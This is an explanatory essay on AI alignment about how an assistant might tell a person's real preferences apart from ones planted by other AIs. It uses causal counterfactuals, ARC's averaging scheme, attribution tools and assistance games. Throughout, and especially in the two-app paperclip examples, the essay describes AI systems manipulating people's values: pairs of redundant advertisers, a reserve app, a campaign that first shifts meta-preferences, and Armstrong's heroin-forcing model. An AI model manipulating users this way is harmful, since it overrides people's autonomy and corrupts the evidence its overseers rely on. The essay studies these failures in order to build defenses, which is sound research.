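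The app that waits is a case of preemption, in which one cause acts first and a backup never has to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires, and the second sees this and holds back. If the first had not fired, the second would have killed the dictator, yet the first assassin's shot clearly caused the death. Lewis handled this case with a chain of dependence through an intermediate event, the bullet's flight. The bullet would not be in the air if the first assassin had not fired, and the dictator would have lived without the bullet, because by then the second assassin had already stood down.

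An assistant could try the same thing with the apps by changing something after the shopping app has stopped intervening but before the person's new preference has fully formed. This works only if the shopping app has stopped for good. An AI can keep checking for years whether the person still likes paperclips and intervene whenever they waver, which would leave no safe moment to make the change.

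Lewis was less worried about firing squads, because he thought common sense was often undecided about redundant causes of that kind. He was happy to settle the unclear cases with whichever theory did best on the clear ones. That is reasonable for someone defining a word, but an AI that has to act on a person's preferences can't do the same, because the answer determines whether it makes paperclips.

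Describing the effect in more detail might also solve the problem. In one of Lewis's examples, you shoot a man whom seven other gunmen are stalking, and he dies on Tuesday, face down on the ground. If you hadn't fired, he would have died on Wednesday, slumped in a chair. If those count as two different deaths, the one that occurred depended on you. Lewis also imagines a neuron that fires more vigorously when two others stimulate it than when only one does. Similarly, two advertisements might make a person keener on paperclips than one would, so that redrawing either advertisement lowers their rating of the paperclip future from 1 to 0.9.

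A careful assistant would notice the drop, but the drop would show only that the advertisement had some effect on how strongly the person felt. An advertisement could have that effect on a lifelong enthusiast too. The paperclip future would also still have the highest rating, at 0.9. Lewis himself didn't want to treat every difference in time or manner as a different event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if we did, a large dinner that slowed down a poison would count as a cause of the victim's death.

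### Changing or freezing the other causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential repair in 2001. They kept the but-for test but allowed one to apply it in circumstances that differ from the actual ones. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates it with a forest fire. An arsonist drops a lit match and lightning strikes a tree, and either would have been enough to burn down the forest. Using 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equation is:

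fire = max(lightning, match)

If the match stays at its actual value of 1, there is still a fire without the lightning. So one first sets the match to 0. Whether there is a fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. By the same argument with the roles swapped, the match is also a cause.

The same equation applies to the two apps, with the person's enthusiasm in place of the fire and the converting advertisements in place of the lightning and the match. If the assistant first replaces the shopping app's advertisement with a harmless one, the manipulated person's preferences depend on what the video app shows. A lifelong enthusiast would still like paperclips if the assistant replaced either advertisement or both. This comparison therefore distinguishes the two people, which counterfactuals that vary a single decision could not do.

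But allowing any change would wrongly count some events as causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If we could simply delete Suzy's throw, Billy's would count as a cause of the shattering, even though his rock never touched the bottle. Halpern and Pearl solved this by adding variables for whose rock hits, and requiring that the supposed cause still produce the effect when we hold such facts at their actual values. If we delete Suzy's throw but hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle, the bottle doesn't shatter, so Billy's throw isn't a cause.

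Halpern later simplified the definition so that one may freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. For Suzy, one freezes the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, removes her throw, and finds the bottle intact. This is the same step as holding the waiting app at "idle", and it identifies the video app's advertisement as the cause. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) takes a similar approach to backups. In its test, one replaces both the actual cause and the backups it preempted with actions that do nothing, then checks whether the effect still occurs.

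Freezing cannot help with the forest fire, since both the lightning and the match actually happened. Under Halpern's modified definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause of the fire, and each alone is only part of a cause. Philosophers disagree about this. *Overdetermining Causes* contrasts individualism, which counts each redundant cause as a cause, with collectivism, which counts only the combination, and notes that a simple but-for analysis leads to collectivism. Whichever view is right, the assistant has to change both advertisements to see what the person would want without them.

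Freezing can also mislead. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. But if we freeze the fact that the train did not take the left-hand track and imagine that the engineer left the switch alone, the train has nowhere to go, and flipping the switch looks like a cause of its arrival. Halpern deals with this by discounting abnormal situations, such as one in which the switch points left but the train doesn't go left.

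The same mistake could make a sturdy preference look fragile. Suppose the driver's navigation app tells her about the coast road, and her sister would have told her that evening if the app hadn't. An assistant that imagined the app silent but held the sister's silence fixed would conclude that the driver's fondness for the coast road depended entirely on the app. The definition of causation doesn't specify whether to hold the sister's silence fixed or let her respond, so the assistant has to judge which alternatives are relevant.

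Adding detail about the mechanism can also change whether an event counts as a cause. Halpern shows that if the model of the forest fire includes whether the lightning, the match or both were responsible, even his modified definition counts the lightning by itself as a cause. An assistant that knew how each advertisement affected the person might be able to do something similar, but ARC meant its averaging rule to work without that knowledge.

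Varying the AIs two at a time is not enough either. Halpern discusses an election that a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. At least eight voters would have had to switch sides to change the result, since with seven switches the candidate would still have won by 10 to 9. With manipulation, it may be necessary to vary every AI at once, because one success may be enough. If ten apps each show an advertisement that would convert the person by itself, the assistant can replace any nine of them and the person will still want paperclips.

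## Varying every AI's decision at once

Christiano's remedy is a joint counterfactual, which varies the decisions of all the relevant AIs together. In the example with two apps, the assistant replaces both advertisements with random ones at the same time and predicts what the person would then want. It repeats this many times and averages the ratings as before.

Christiano offered this as a hope and said he didn't know whether it was realistic. He thought it wasn't that much harder than varying one decision, which is already hard, and guessed that if the approach failed, it would also fail in more mundane cases. He is right that it doesn't take much more computation. But the assistant also has to know what every other AI could have done, how likely each option was, whether the AIs' choices are linked, and how the AIs would respond to each other.

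### What a joint redraw reveals

Compare the person whom both apps manipulated with the person who has always loved paperclips. If one advertisement in 1,000 converts the viewer, these are the chances that each of them ends up an enthusiast:

| Advertisements the assistant redraws | Manipulated person | Lifelong enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% |
| The video app's | 100% | 100% |
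| The shopping app's | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 0.2% | 100% |

Only the last row separates the two people. For the manipulated person, the average rating is now 0.002 for the paperclip future and about 0.8 for the future in which people keep their resources, so the assistant doesn't make paperclips. For the lifelong enthusiast, the paperclip future still averages 1. Redrawing both advertisements also works when one app is waiting in reserve or when the apps promote different goals.

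Under Halpern's modified definition, the two advertisements are jointly the cause, like the lightning and the arsonist's match. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) also follows Halpern in assigning each cause a degree of responsibility. The lightning and the match get 1/2 each, but each would get 1 if the fire had needed both. By the same measure, ten apps that would each have converted the person on their own get only 1/10 each, although together they determined what the person wants.

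The assistant can't rerun the person's life, so it has to predict the last row of the table. That row is harder to predict than the ones above it because, unlike them, it depends on what the person originally liked. This dependence makes the joint counterfactual informative, but it also means the assistant needs some evidence about those tastes. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that several causal models can fit the same observations but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise.

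ARC's scheme partly avoids this because the assistant makes its predictions before the person sees the advertisements, using what it has learned about the person so far. The redraws reveal knowledge the assistant already has about how this person would develop. If the apps had been influencing the person since before the assistant arrived, it would have to rely more on what it has learned about other people.

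### More AIs, more accidents

Suppose n AIs each take an action drawn at random, and each action has an independent chance q of converting the person. The person keeps their original preference only if every draw is harmless, which has probability (1 − q)^n. The converted share is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

The middle column of the table gives this share when q is 0.001. The last column gives the value of q above which the averaging rule would choose the paperclip future, with the same ratings as before.

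| AIs | Converted share if q = 0.1% | Value of q at which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.59% |
| 693 | 50% | 0.085% |

When every AI's decision is redrawn at random, no AI deliberately picks an advertisement that converts the person, but some random draws will still convert them by accident. This becomes more likely as the number of AIs grows. With 693 or more AIs, more than half of the possible versions of the person are enthusiasts. The averaging rule fails slightly earlier, at 588 AIs, because converted viewers rate the paperclip future higher than unconverted viewers rate the alternative.

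This is a worst case, since the formula assumes that every accident pushes the person towards paperclips. If accidents led to hundreds of different goals, the person would keep the original preference in about half the versions even with 693 AIs, and no other preference would be nearly as common. How much the accidents matter therefore depends on whether AIs tend to push people towards the same goal.

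On the other hand, n should count decisions, and one AI can make many of them. A person who sees 20 advertisements a day for five years sees 36,500. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of converting the person, almost no version of this person would keep their original preference. To keep the converted share below 5 percent, q would have to be below about one in 700,000. Ordinary advertisements probably meet that standard, because people see huge numbers of them and very rarely devote their lives to a product as a result. We have less experience with chatbots that hold long personal conversations.

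### Sampling the combinations

If 100 AIs each have 1,000 options, there are 10^300 possible combinations. Instead of going through them all, the assistant can draw one option for each AI, predict what the person would want, and repeat. After 10,000 predictions, the standard error of the converted share is at most half a percentage point. This bound is the same for any number of AIs, though each prediction has to take more decisions into account when there are more of them.

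Working out which AI is to blame takes far more computation. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for finding the step that caused an AI agent to fail, for example by issuing a refund it shouldn't have. The tool redraws the agent's decision at one step, lets the run continue from there, and measures how often the failure still occurs. Shah points out that examining one step at a time gives wrong answers when steps interact. If a failure requires two bad steps, each seems fully responsible while the other stays bad, and irrelevant once the other is redrawn. If two AIs manipulate a person and either would succeed alone, each seems irrelevant while the other keeps manipulating, and fully responsible once the other's decision is redrawn.

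Shah's solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It averages a step's contribution over every set of other steps to hold fixed. The number of sets doubles with each additional step, so Shah estimates the average by sampling. In a test with a known answer, the method gave 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that were responsible and about 0 to a third that played no part. The total was 0.909, against an exact value of 0.91. So far, Shah has checked the method only on small artificial cases like this one.

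To infer what the person would have preferred, an assistant needs only one of Shah's sets, the one in which every AI's decision can vary. It doesn't have to work out how much each AI is to blame for any manipulation.

Other recent tools for diagnosing groups of AI agents also concentrate on single decisions. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes one called C3, which keeps the conversation fixed up to a chosen point and samples alternative messages from one agent. When no single correction would fix a failure, *DCFA* (2026) blames the error whose correction would help most. This rule suits a developer who wants to know what to repair first, but it can't distinguish between two redundant manipulators, because correcting only one of them doesn't help at all.

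### What the other AIs could have done

The assistant has a record of the options it considered, but it has to work out what options another AI had. ARC discussed this problem in its 2021 report, under the heading of sophisticated attackers. To steer someone towards paperclips, an attacker must understand the long-term consequences of many possible actions. ARC hoped that an equally sophisticated assistant could understand them too, and would find that the person doesn't value paperclips in most of the worlds that look equally good to them. To do this, the assistant would have to average over the adversaries' possible actions as well as its own. ARC's doubts about getting counterfactual answers from an AI apply especially here, although ARC thought the AI must in some sense already be reasoning about these counterfactuals.

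An assistant that has no idea an adversary exists can't defend against it. ARC thought the assistant would most likely know that an adversary is at work but be unable to identify any of the specific actions the adversary considered. Similarly, a chess beginner can expect a grandmaster to beat them without being able to predict the moves. ARC hoped the same abstract reasoning would also provide the counterfactuals. If the assistant expects the person to love paperclips because a brilliant marketer is aiming for that, it can also expect that the person wouldn't love them if the marketer had chosen carelessly. ARC called this plausible but far from certain.

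There is some reason to think the joint counterfactual may be easier to predict than what will actually happen. The assistant mostly needs to know what ordinary advertisements do to someone, and there is far more evidence about that than about the effect of a brilliantly chosen advertisement, which it would need to know to predict the actual outcome.

But the assistant also needs a complete list of the manipulators. If it misses one, that AI's advertisement still converts the person in every redraw, so every version of the person loves paperclips. If the assistant has a 99 percent chance of noticing each manipulator, it has a 10 percent chance of missing at least one when there are ten, and a 63 percent chance when there are 100.

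Christiano's claim seems too generous here. A method that can describe one other AI's options can probably describe a tenth AI's in the same way. But when there are several manipulators, the assistant's list of AIs may be incomplete, a problem that doesn't arise when there is only one.

### Which options to draw from

The chance q depends on which options the assistant counts. Suppose it counts the options the AI considered, as Christiano intended. A crude AI might consider 1,000 advertisements at random, but a more capable one would probably discard weak candidates early and compare only the promising ones. If half the options it considered were manipulative, the converted share would be 50 percent with one AI and 75 percent with two, and the averaging rule would choose paperclips in both cases.

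So this difficulty already exists with one AI, and adding AIs makes it worse. With ten AIs, the rule fails once about 6 percent of each AI's options are manipulative. A share that small would be easy to overlook when checking any one AI.

The assistant could draw decisions from something other than the AI's own shortlist. Shah's tool redraws a decision from the agent's unchanged policy. This is a good way to study mistakes, because an agent that chose badly by chance will often choose better on a second try. But a reliable manipulator would choose the converting advertisement again.

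*MACIE* (2025) describes a method for explaining how groups of AI agents behave. The method replaces one agent's actions with those of a baseline policy and lets the others respond. The user can pick a policy that acts at random, one that does nothing, or an earlier, less capable version of the agent. None of these is obviously right for an AI that advises people. A chatbot that chose words at random would produce gibberish, and one that did nothing might leave the person without help they rely on. An earlier version may be too weak to find the rare message that converts someone, but it would also give worse advice.

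The choice matters more as the assistant varies more of the person's surroundings. ARC imagines that people slowly go crazy in most mixtures of gases other than the normal atmosphere. An assistant that averaged over many mixtures would conclude that going crazy was the correct result of careful thought. It could make a similar mistake if it randomly varied the decisions of every AI that controls a person's heating, medication and news. ARC makes an exception for the conditions people are adapted to, but this offers little guidance about which AI advice counts as normal.

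### Copies of the same model

The formula for n AIs assumes that their draws are independent, which may be wrong when several apps run copies of one model. Suppose two apps do, and 30 percent of the options each copy considers would convert the viewer. If the assistant draws separately for each app, the converted share is 51 percent and the averaging rule chooses paperclips. If it applies one draw to both, the share is 30 percent and the rule rejects paperclips.

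MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, discuss a similar ambiguity in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, your opponent runs the same source code as you. You do best by betraying an opponent who cooperates, but you both do better if you both cooperate than if you both betray each other. Changing your policy could mean changing only what your own copy of the code does, which leaves your twin's behaviour the same. MacDermott and colleagues call this the physical notion of causality, which is the one Pearl uses. Changing your policy could also mean changing what the code does wherever it runs, so that your twin's behaviour changes too. They call this a logical notion.

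If the assistant uses the physical notion, it can change one copy's decision while the other copy keeps manipulating, so a single-decision counterfactual fails as before. With the logical notion, changing one copy's decision changes both, so a single-decision counterfactual is already a joint one. A hundred copies would then cause no more accidents than one, provided people don't find a message more convincing because a hundred apps repeat it.

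The logical notion seems more sensible for exact copies that receive the same inputs. But developers often give a shared model different instructions in different apps, and two companies' models can behave alike without being copies. In those cases, the assistant would have to estimate how closely the AIs' decisions are related. Existing methods don't always allow for related decisions. Triantafyllou and colleagues, for example, assume that the hidden sources of randomness behind different agents' decisions are independent.

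### Acts or policies

The assistant must also decide whether to redraw an AI's acts or its policy. If it redraws only today's advertisement, a manipulator can notice that the person still doesn't care about paperclips and try again tomorrow. Redrawing every advertisement for five years would prevent this, but an adviser redrawn in the same way would give unrelated answers from one minute to the next, so it would not much resemble the advisers people use. Redrawing the policy keeps the behaviour coherent, but the options are then entire strategies, and an ordinary range of strategies is harder to define.

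ARC had not seen any other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, and it didn't know whether its scheme would raise the same philosophical questions as other work on counterfactuals. The closest formal work is on causality in games. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a variable to the causal model for each agent's decision rule, with arrows showing which other rules it depends on. One can then model a change made before the agents choose their policies, when they can still adapt to it, or after, when they no longer can.

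In the paper's example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system can see whether the worker went but not how hard they work. If someone forces the worker to go without the firm's knowledge, the hiring system keeps its existing rule, and the worker's expected payoff is −1.5 or 3.5, depending on that rule. If instead a lottery decides who goes and the firm knows this, going to university no longer reveals anything about the worker, so the hiring system changes its rule and always offers them a job. The worker's expected payoff is then 4.25.

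Similarly, if the assistant redraws only the video app's policy and the shopping app finds out, the shopping app may try harder to convert the person. If the assistant redraws the policies of all the AIs, none of them can adapt in this way, but the companies that run the apps still can. A company that wants to sell paperclips would probably replace an app that had started showing random advertisements, so the assistant has to decide whether to vary the company's decisions too.

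How people and AIs respond to a changed decision can make a large difference to the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but they estimated that it would have had an 82 percent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at one step. They attributed about 46 percent of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to the override's direct influence on the patient's condition. An analysis that held everyone's later decisions fixed would miss the effect of those later actions.

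An assistant may not know which AIs can respond to which. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) models this kind of uncertainty with causal Bayesian games, whose players can have different beliefs about the causal structure of their situation. But in these games one player's decision can't directly influence another's, so they can't represent a shopping app that watches the video app and waits. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) build a game from a causal model by treating the agents' moves as interventions, and note that there has been little research on causality among strategic agents. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a complete account of the possible interventions in such games. So researchers can describe a joint counterfactual precisely, but they still have to decide which one reveals what a person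 wants.

Because the agents have policies, we must also decide how much of the actual world to carry over into the imagined one. Hammond and colleagues consider two methods. The simpler one is to work out every agent's policy afresh after the change, but this discards evidence about how the agents really behave. The other is to keep every policy that the change doesn't affect, which uses more of the evidence but takes more work. They mostly use the simpler method.

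Even then, there may be more than one answer. A game can have several equilibria, meaning combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own, and Hammond and colleagues' method gives an answer for each. In the university example, the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5 depending on the equilibrium. If the assistant lets some AIs adapt, they might settle into either an equilibrium that leaves the person's tastes alone or one that changes them. The assistant could assign a probability to each equilibrium, or it could trust a preference only if it appears in all of them. The stricter test would protect people from more kinds of manipulation, but a lifelong enthusiasm for paperclips would fail it if the AIs talked the person out of it in even one equilibrium.

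## Telling helpful arguments from manipulation

Even if the assistant could list every AI and redraw all their decisions sensibly, averaging would still remove rare influences on a person, including some that are good for them. Christiano's exchange with Wei Dai also touched on this problem. A friend's correct argument can change someone's mind as thoroughly as the paperclip advertisement does, and averaging removes both influences.

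### One conversation in a thousand

Suppose an assistant must judge whether its user would prefer a future with octopus farms or one without them. She likes cheap seafood and has never thought much about octopuses, so she would rate the future with farms 0.8 and the other 0.6. Then a friend who studies animals explains over dinner why octopuses suffer badly in captivity. The argument is sound, and she would still accept it after years of thought. She now rates the future with farms 0.1 and the one without them 0.9.

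She could have had any of 1,000 conversations that evening. They all looked equally good to her beforehand, and only one contains the argument. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

| Outcome | Rating after hearing the argument | Rating after each of the other 999 conversations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus farms | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7993 |
| No octopus farms | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6003 |

The averaging rule favours the farms. The friend can still speak, and the woman can still stop eating octopus, but the assistant treats her new opinion as a fluke. The numbers would be the same if her friend had told her an equally convincing false story, because the rule counts how many versions of her hold each view, regardless of how they reached it.

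ARC's proposal relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody is aiming for it. But a well-meaning friend who spends a week working out how to explain something is also choosing her words for their effect, as good teachers do every day, so her good intentions don't help us tell helpful arguments from manipulation.

A more common argument could reverse the ranking. If a share p of the conversations contained it, the farms would average 0.8 − 0.7p and the alternative 0.6 + 0.3p, so the alternative would rank higher once p exceeded 20 percent. A rare argument can have the same effect if people have many chances to hear it. Suppose the assistant redraws a conversation every day instead of a single dinner, and each conversation has a one in 1,000 chance of containing the argument. More than 20 percent of her possible versions would have heard it after 224 days, and 84 percent after five years.

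Averaging over long periods may favour the truth, because several people can discover a sound argument independently, whereas subtle manipulation usually requires someone who is trying to manipulate. But accidental conversions build up by the same formula, and an argument that only one person has thought of stays rare.

### What ARC claims for the filter

ARC accepted the point. If its scheme works, it filters out anything in the environment that significantly changes a person's values, unless the person specifically wants that influence. ARC compared this to food. Most arrangements of atoms that someone could swallow are not food, but people specifically want to work out which ones are, so the scheme wouldn't treat dinner as a strange influence to average away.

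The exception works because the average covers only courses of events that look equally good in advance. If the woman says she wants to hear what her friend knows about octopuses, evenings without that conversation no longer look as good to her, and the assistant can leave them out of the average. She can also use an honest AI to check facts she already knows how to ask about, such as whether her friend is lying or being paid by a seafood company's rival.

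But she may be unable to decide whether her friend is being helpful or manipulative, or even to define the difference. ARC doubted that the methods in its report would then give an AI any reason to clarify the difference for her. The commenter who raised the objection replied that the scheme had looked more ambitious on a first reading, and suggested that ARC state explicitly that letting helpful arguments through would require additional ideas.

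The filter is easier to defend as a temporary protection. Someone who misses a good argument may hear it again later, but someone persuaded to value paperclips may give away everything they own. ARC also wants AI systems to leave most hard questions until people have had time to think. Some decisions can't wait, though. People will keep eating octopuses in the meantime, and if the friend is right, the delay will harm the octopuses.

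### Protecting one's own thinking

ARC mentioned three things people could do about the influences its scheme can't sort.

People could split up and reflect separately until they are wise enough to judge who is safe to talk to, perhaps by examining each other's histories. Christiano has pointed out elsewhere that this would make it harder for them to settle disagreements, learn from others' experience, and stay sane. Meeting again may also be hard, since either side could have become hostile while they were apart. And a group that thinks alone can reach absurd conclusions that would normally have put it at a disadvantage against better-informed competitors. Wei Dai is more worried than Christiano about failures of deliberation. He thought they could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half, while Christiano's guesses added up to a loss of about a fifth.

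People could instead talk only to those they trust, but a trusted friend may be repeating what a manipulative AI told them. Wei Dai discusses this danger in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* and writes that cutting off all contact would prevent it but badly damage a person's own moral development. Someone who suspects they are wrong about something important would lose a lot by telling their AI to block every message that might change their values, while someone already sure of their values would lose little.

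ARC's last suggestion was for people to make early commitments, such as not using powerful AI advisers. It warned that people would have only a short time to make them. Anyone who gave up AI advisers would lose good advice along with bad, and might fall behind rivals who still used them. They would also still hear from people whose AI advisers had helped decide what to say. A commitment that is hard to reverse also depends on what the person believed when making it. Christiano was worried enough about people locking in poor views that he leaned towards restricting some of the binding commitments AI could make possible.

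### When most versions of a person go wrong

When averaging is applied to the octopus argument, 999 ordinary versions of a person outweigh the one well-informed version. ARC's atmosphere example is more extreme because most mixtures of gases other than normal air slowly drive people crazy, so the ordinary version is rare.

People who breathe the wrong mixture feel fine at first, and their thinking goes off the rails so gradually that an outside observer can't tell. The average then counts the opinions of people who breathe normal air as the unusual ones. (If each mixture drove people crazy in an unrelated direction, their ratings would partly cancel out, so the danger is greatest when the errors have a common direction.)

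The average treats these cases alike:

| Rare condition | People who experience it | What averaging does |
|---|---|---|
| A paperclip advertisement | Manipulated | Discounts a view they would not have wanted |
| A friend's sound argument | Better informed | Discounts a view they would keep on reflection |
| Normal air | The only ones thinking clearly | Discounts the sane view |

ARC proposes treating the average as a default that other reasons can override. One such reason is that a situation closely resembles the environment people have historically lived in. The AI can start from the principle that people should, where possible, live in the conditions they are adapted to, and then look for the new conditions most like those. It doesn't need to understand why the air matters. If it is unsure, it can isolate people from certain changes or agree with other AIs to change things slowly. ARC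 expected this to be easier than detecting manipulation, because there is no intelligent opponent and a slow, conservative path needs only fairly simple reasoning.

How often an AI would need the exception depends on how far from familiar conditions people can still think well. Wei Dai suspects that humans behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and that some arguments are extremely persuasive but wrong. A researcher who discussed this with him mostly agreed, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in.

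The exception wouldn't help the octopus argument. All 1,000 conversations take place at an ordinary dinner with a friend, so there is no special reason to let one override the others. A manipulator could also exploit the exception. People have long persuaded their friends over dinner, so a marketer who works through someone's friends may look more natural than a textbook.

### Approving influences in advance

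If no statistical rule can separate the friend from the marketer, the person could decide beforehand which influences to accept. A forum post written in response to the ELK report explains why the timing of such judgments matters. In the report's simplest training method, the AI predicts what will follow from an action and a person rates the prediction:

t = f(s, a), r = H(t)

Here s is the current situation, a is a series of actions, t is the predicted course of events, and r is the rating the person H gives t. This is a foresight evaluation because the person gives the rating before the AI acts. In a hindsight evaluation, the AI acts first and the person then rates what happened. The paperclip advertisement gets a low rating in foresight because the person sees a prediction of themselves obsessed with paperclips and rejects it. It gets a very high rating in hindsight because by then the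 person loves paperclips.

But the post warns of "hindsight creep", in which an evaluation that seems to use foresight comes to depend on hindsight. Paperclips are an unusually easy case. A realistic future might contain strange technologies, ideologies and social norms, and a person today might not know whether its inhabitants are happy because things went well or because something manipulated them. The evaluator might then want to ask the inhabitants, but that would be relying on hindsight. Hindsight can also enter through the evidence. If the AI predicts only what people in the future will write about their world, the evaluator can do little except repeat their opinion.

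ARC's delegates judge other possible futures rather than their own, which avoids the most obvious form of this problem. The post argues that they would still face much the same difficulty, because those futures could be very different from their own. One of the ELK report's authors replied that later delegates would at least know much more, and agreed that people today can't judge a realistic distant future. ARC internally used the name "flourishing-prime" for a bad outcome that is very hard to distinguish from a good one.

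The reply disagreed about how hard the necessary judgments are. Ideally, these judgments would resemble the ordinary decisions people make about what to do tomorrow. Each delegate judges only the near future, so nobody has to keep up with the most capable AI, as long as AI systems protect people while they take their time.

For these judgments, the reply proposed something more like a whitelist than an inspection of each AI action for manipulation. People would decide which influences they want, and the scheme would guard against the rest. The woman with the octopus-loving friend might list her friend, a biology course and the novels on her shelf. She wouldn't have to know what any of them will tell her, which is an advantage because nobody can list a new argument before hearing it.

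The problem is that she is approving sources, which can change. Her friend might start using an AI adviser that writes persuasive messages. The reply also included a worry that Wei Dai has often raised. People's views develop through social life, which involves competition, so it may be hard to separate the social influence someone wants from manipulation by people with AI advisers.

Suppose her town holds a meeting about a proposed octopus farm. She wants to hear from her neighbours, and would think less of any opinion she formed without them. But every speaker wants to win, and some have asked an AI which words will move the audience. If she puts the meeting on her list, she accepts those speeches too, but if she leaves it off, she loses her neighbours' views. She could try to exclude AI-written speeches, but a shy farmer may need an AI's help to explain a good point.

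Letting each delegate revise the list would help her learn from experience. It would also give a manipulator a lasting reward for getting onto the list once, because the delegates it influenced would decide whom to add next.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

A whitelist records what someone thinks should be allowed to change them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system has to learn about such meta-preferences, which are preferences about other preferences, to tell welcome changes from manipulation. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and also dislike that about themselves.

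Some of these attitudes concern the future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing good food. A recommender that gave him a taste for them would help him. Ashton and Franklin count it as a harm when a system changes someone's preferences against such a wish or prevents a change they hoped for. The averaging rule risks the second kind of harm, because it might treat a new fondness for mushrooms as an accident and average it away.

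People also have preferences about how their preferences change. They usually welcome changes that come from gathering knowledge or experience for themselves, and object when another party deliberately changes their preferences without permission. A usable test of autonomy is therefore whether the change came about in a way the person had already accepted. Influence can fail this test even if it isn't hidden. Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know about the manipulation and understand how it works, whereas Carroll and colleagues thought manipulation probably had to be covert.

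To apply the test, a recommender could predict how an item would change the user and ask for consent before showing it. Film ratings already do something similar, but they warn viewers about a film's content rather than its effect on them. The recommender could also tell the user which preferences it has inferred. If a user's viewing suggests that they love 1970s musicals, they could confirm this or explain that the viewing was a one-off.

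Asking for consent would stop a lone paperclip advertiser, since few people would agree to watch something that was going to take over their lives. It works less well for the octopus argument. If the assistant tells the woman that a conversation will make her give up a favourite food, she may refuse because she doesn't yet know the reason. She would do better to consent to a kind of influence, such as accurate evidence about animals, whatever she ends up concluding from it.

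Asking for her consent to one influence at a time also fails when there are two manipulators. Suppose both apps plan to show her an advertisement, and either one alone would convert her. If she asks what difference the video app's advertisement will make to her final preferences, an honest assistant answers "none", because the shopping app's would convert her anyway. It gives the same answer about the shopping app's advertisement. She could reasonably agree to both, so the assistant has to ask her about the two advertisements together.

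Meta-preferences can be manipulated as well. An app might praise open-mindedness until its user agrees to try anything once, then show the paperclip advertisement a month later. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission, though they don't know how easy this would be. They cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that too. But resisting a passing temptation is weak evidence that a meta-preference would withstand an AI that can spend years trying to change it.

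The assistant could go by what the user thought before any AI had influenced them. This would exclude the app's influence, but it would also hold a person to the opinions they had at 20 about whom to trust. Or the assistant could redraw the decisions of all the AIs and people around the user, and average what the resulting versions of the user think about influence. The app's lesson in open-mindedness would count for little, but so would the lesson of an unusually good teacher who had taught the user to ask for evidence.

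## Assistance games when preferences can be influenced

Assistance games are meant to give an AI no reason to tamper with evidence about a person's preferences, whereas redrawing the decisions of other AIs is a way to repair that evidence after someone has tampered with it. In an assistance game, the AI and the person share a reward that depends on something only the person knows, so the AI does well by learning it. This seems to remove the motive for manipulation, as long as the person's preferences stay fixed.

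### The formal game

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define an assistance game by these parts:

- a set of states s, which describe the world
- the person's actions a^H and the AI's actions a^R
- a rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) for the probability of each next state
- a parameter θ, which stands for the person's goal and which only the person observes
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players share
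- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know.

At each step the person acts, the AI sees the action and updates its beliefs about θ, and then the AI acts. The two players look for the pair of policies that maximises their expected total reward:

E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …]

Here R_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Researchers also call this setup cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person knows that the AI is learning from them and can choose actions that teach it.

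For the driver and her navigation app, θ could be how many minutes of extra travel the scenery is worth to her. The rule T can change where she is or how heavy the traffic is, but it never changes θ. Suppose the app assigns equal probability to her preferring the coast road or the highway, and the reward is 1 if she ends up on the road she prefers and 0 otherwise. If the app lets her choose freely and follows her choice, the reward is 1. If it persuades her to say "highway" whichever road she prefers, her preference stays the same but her answer gives no information about it, so the expected reward is only 0.5.

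*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) cites a proof that a CIRL system has an incentive to follow instructions when the person gives optimal ones. It also cites work showing that such a system may ignore a less rational person, or ignore instructions because its initial beliefs were wrong.

### A craving that looks like a preference

Armstrong's heroin model shows how an AI can treat θ as a fixed fact and still manipulate someone. The AI assumes that people rationally pursue what they want, and it can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. If it forces the heroin, the person will desperately seek more. Otherwise, they will make a moderate effort to avoid the drug.

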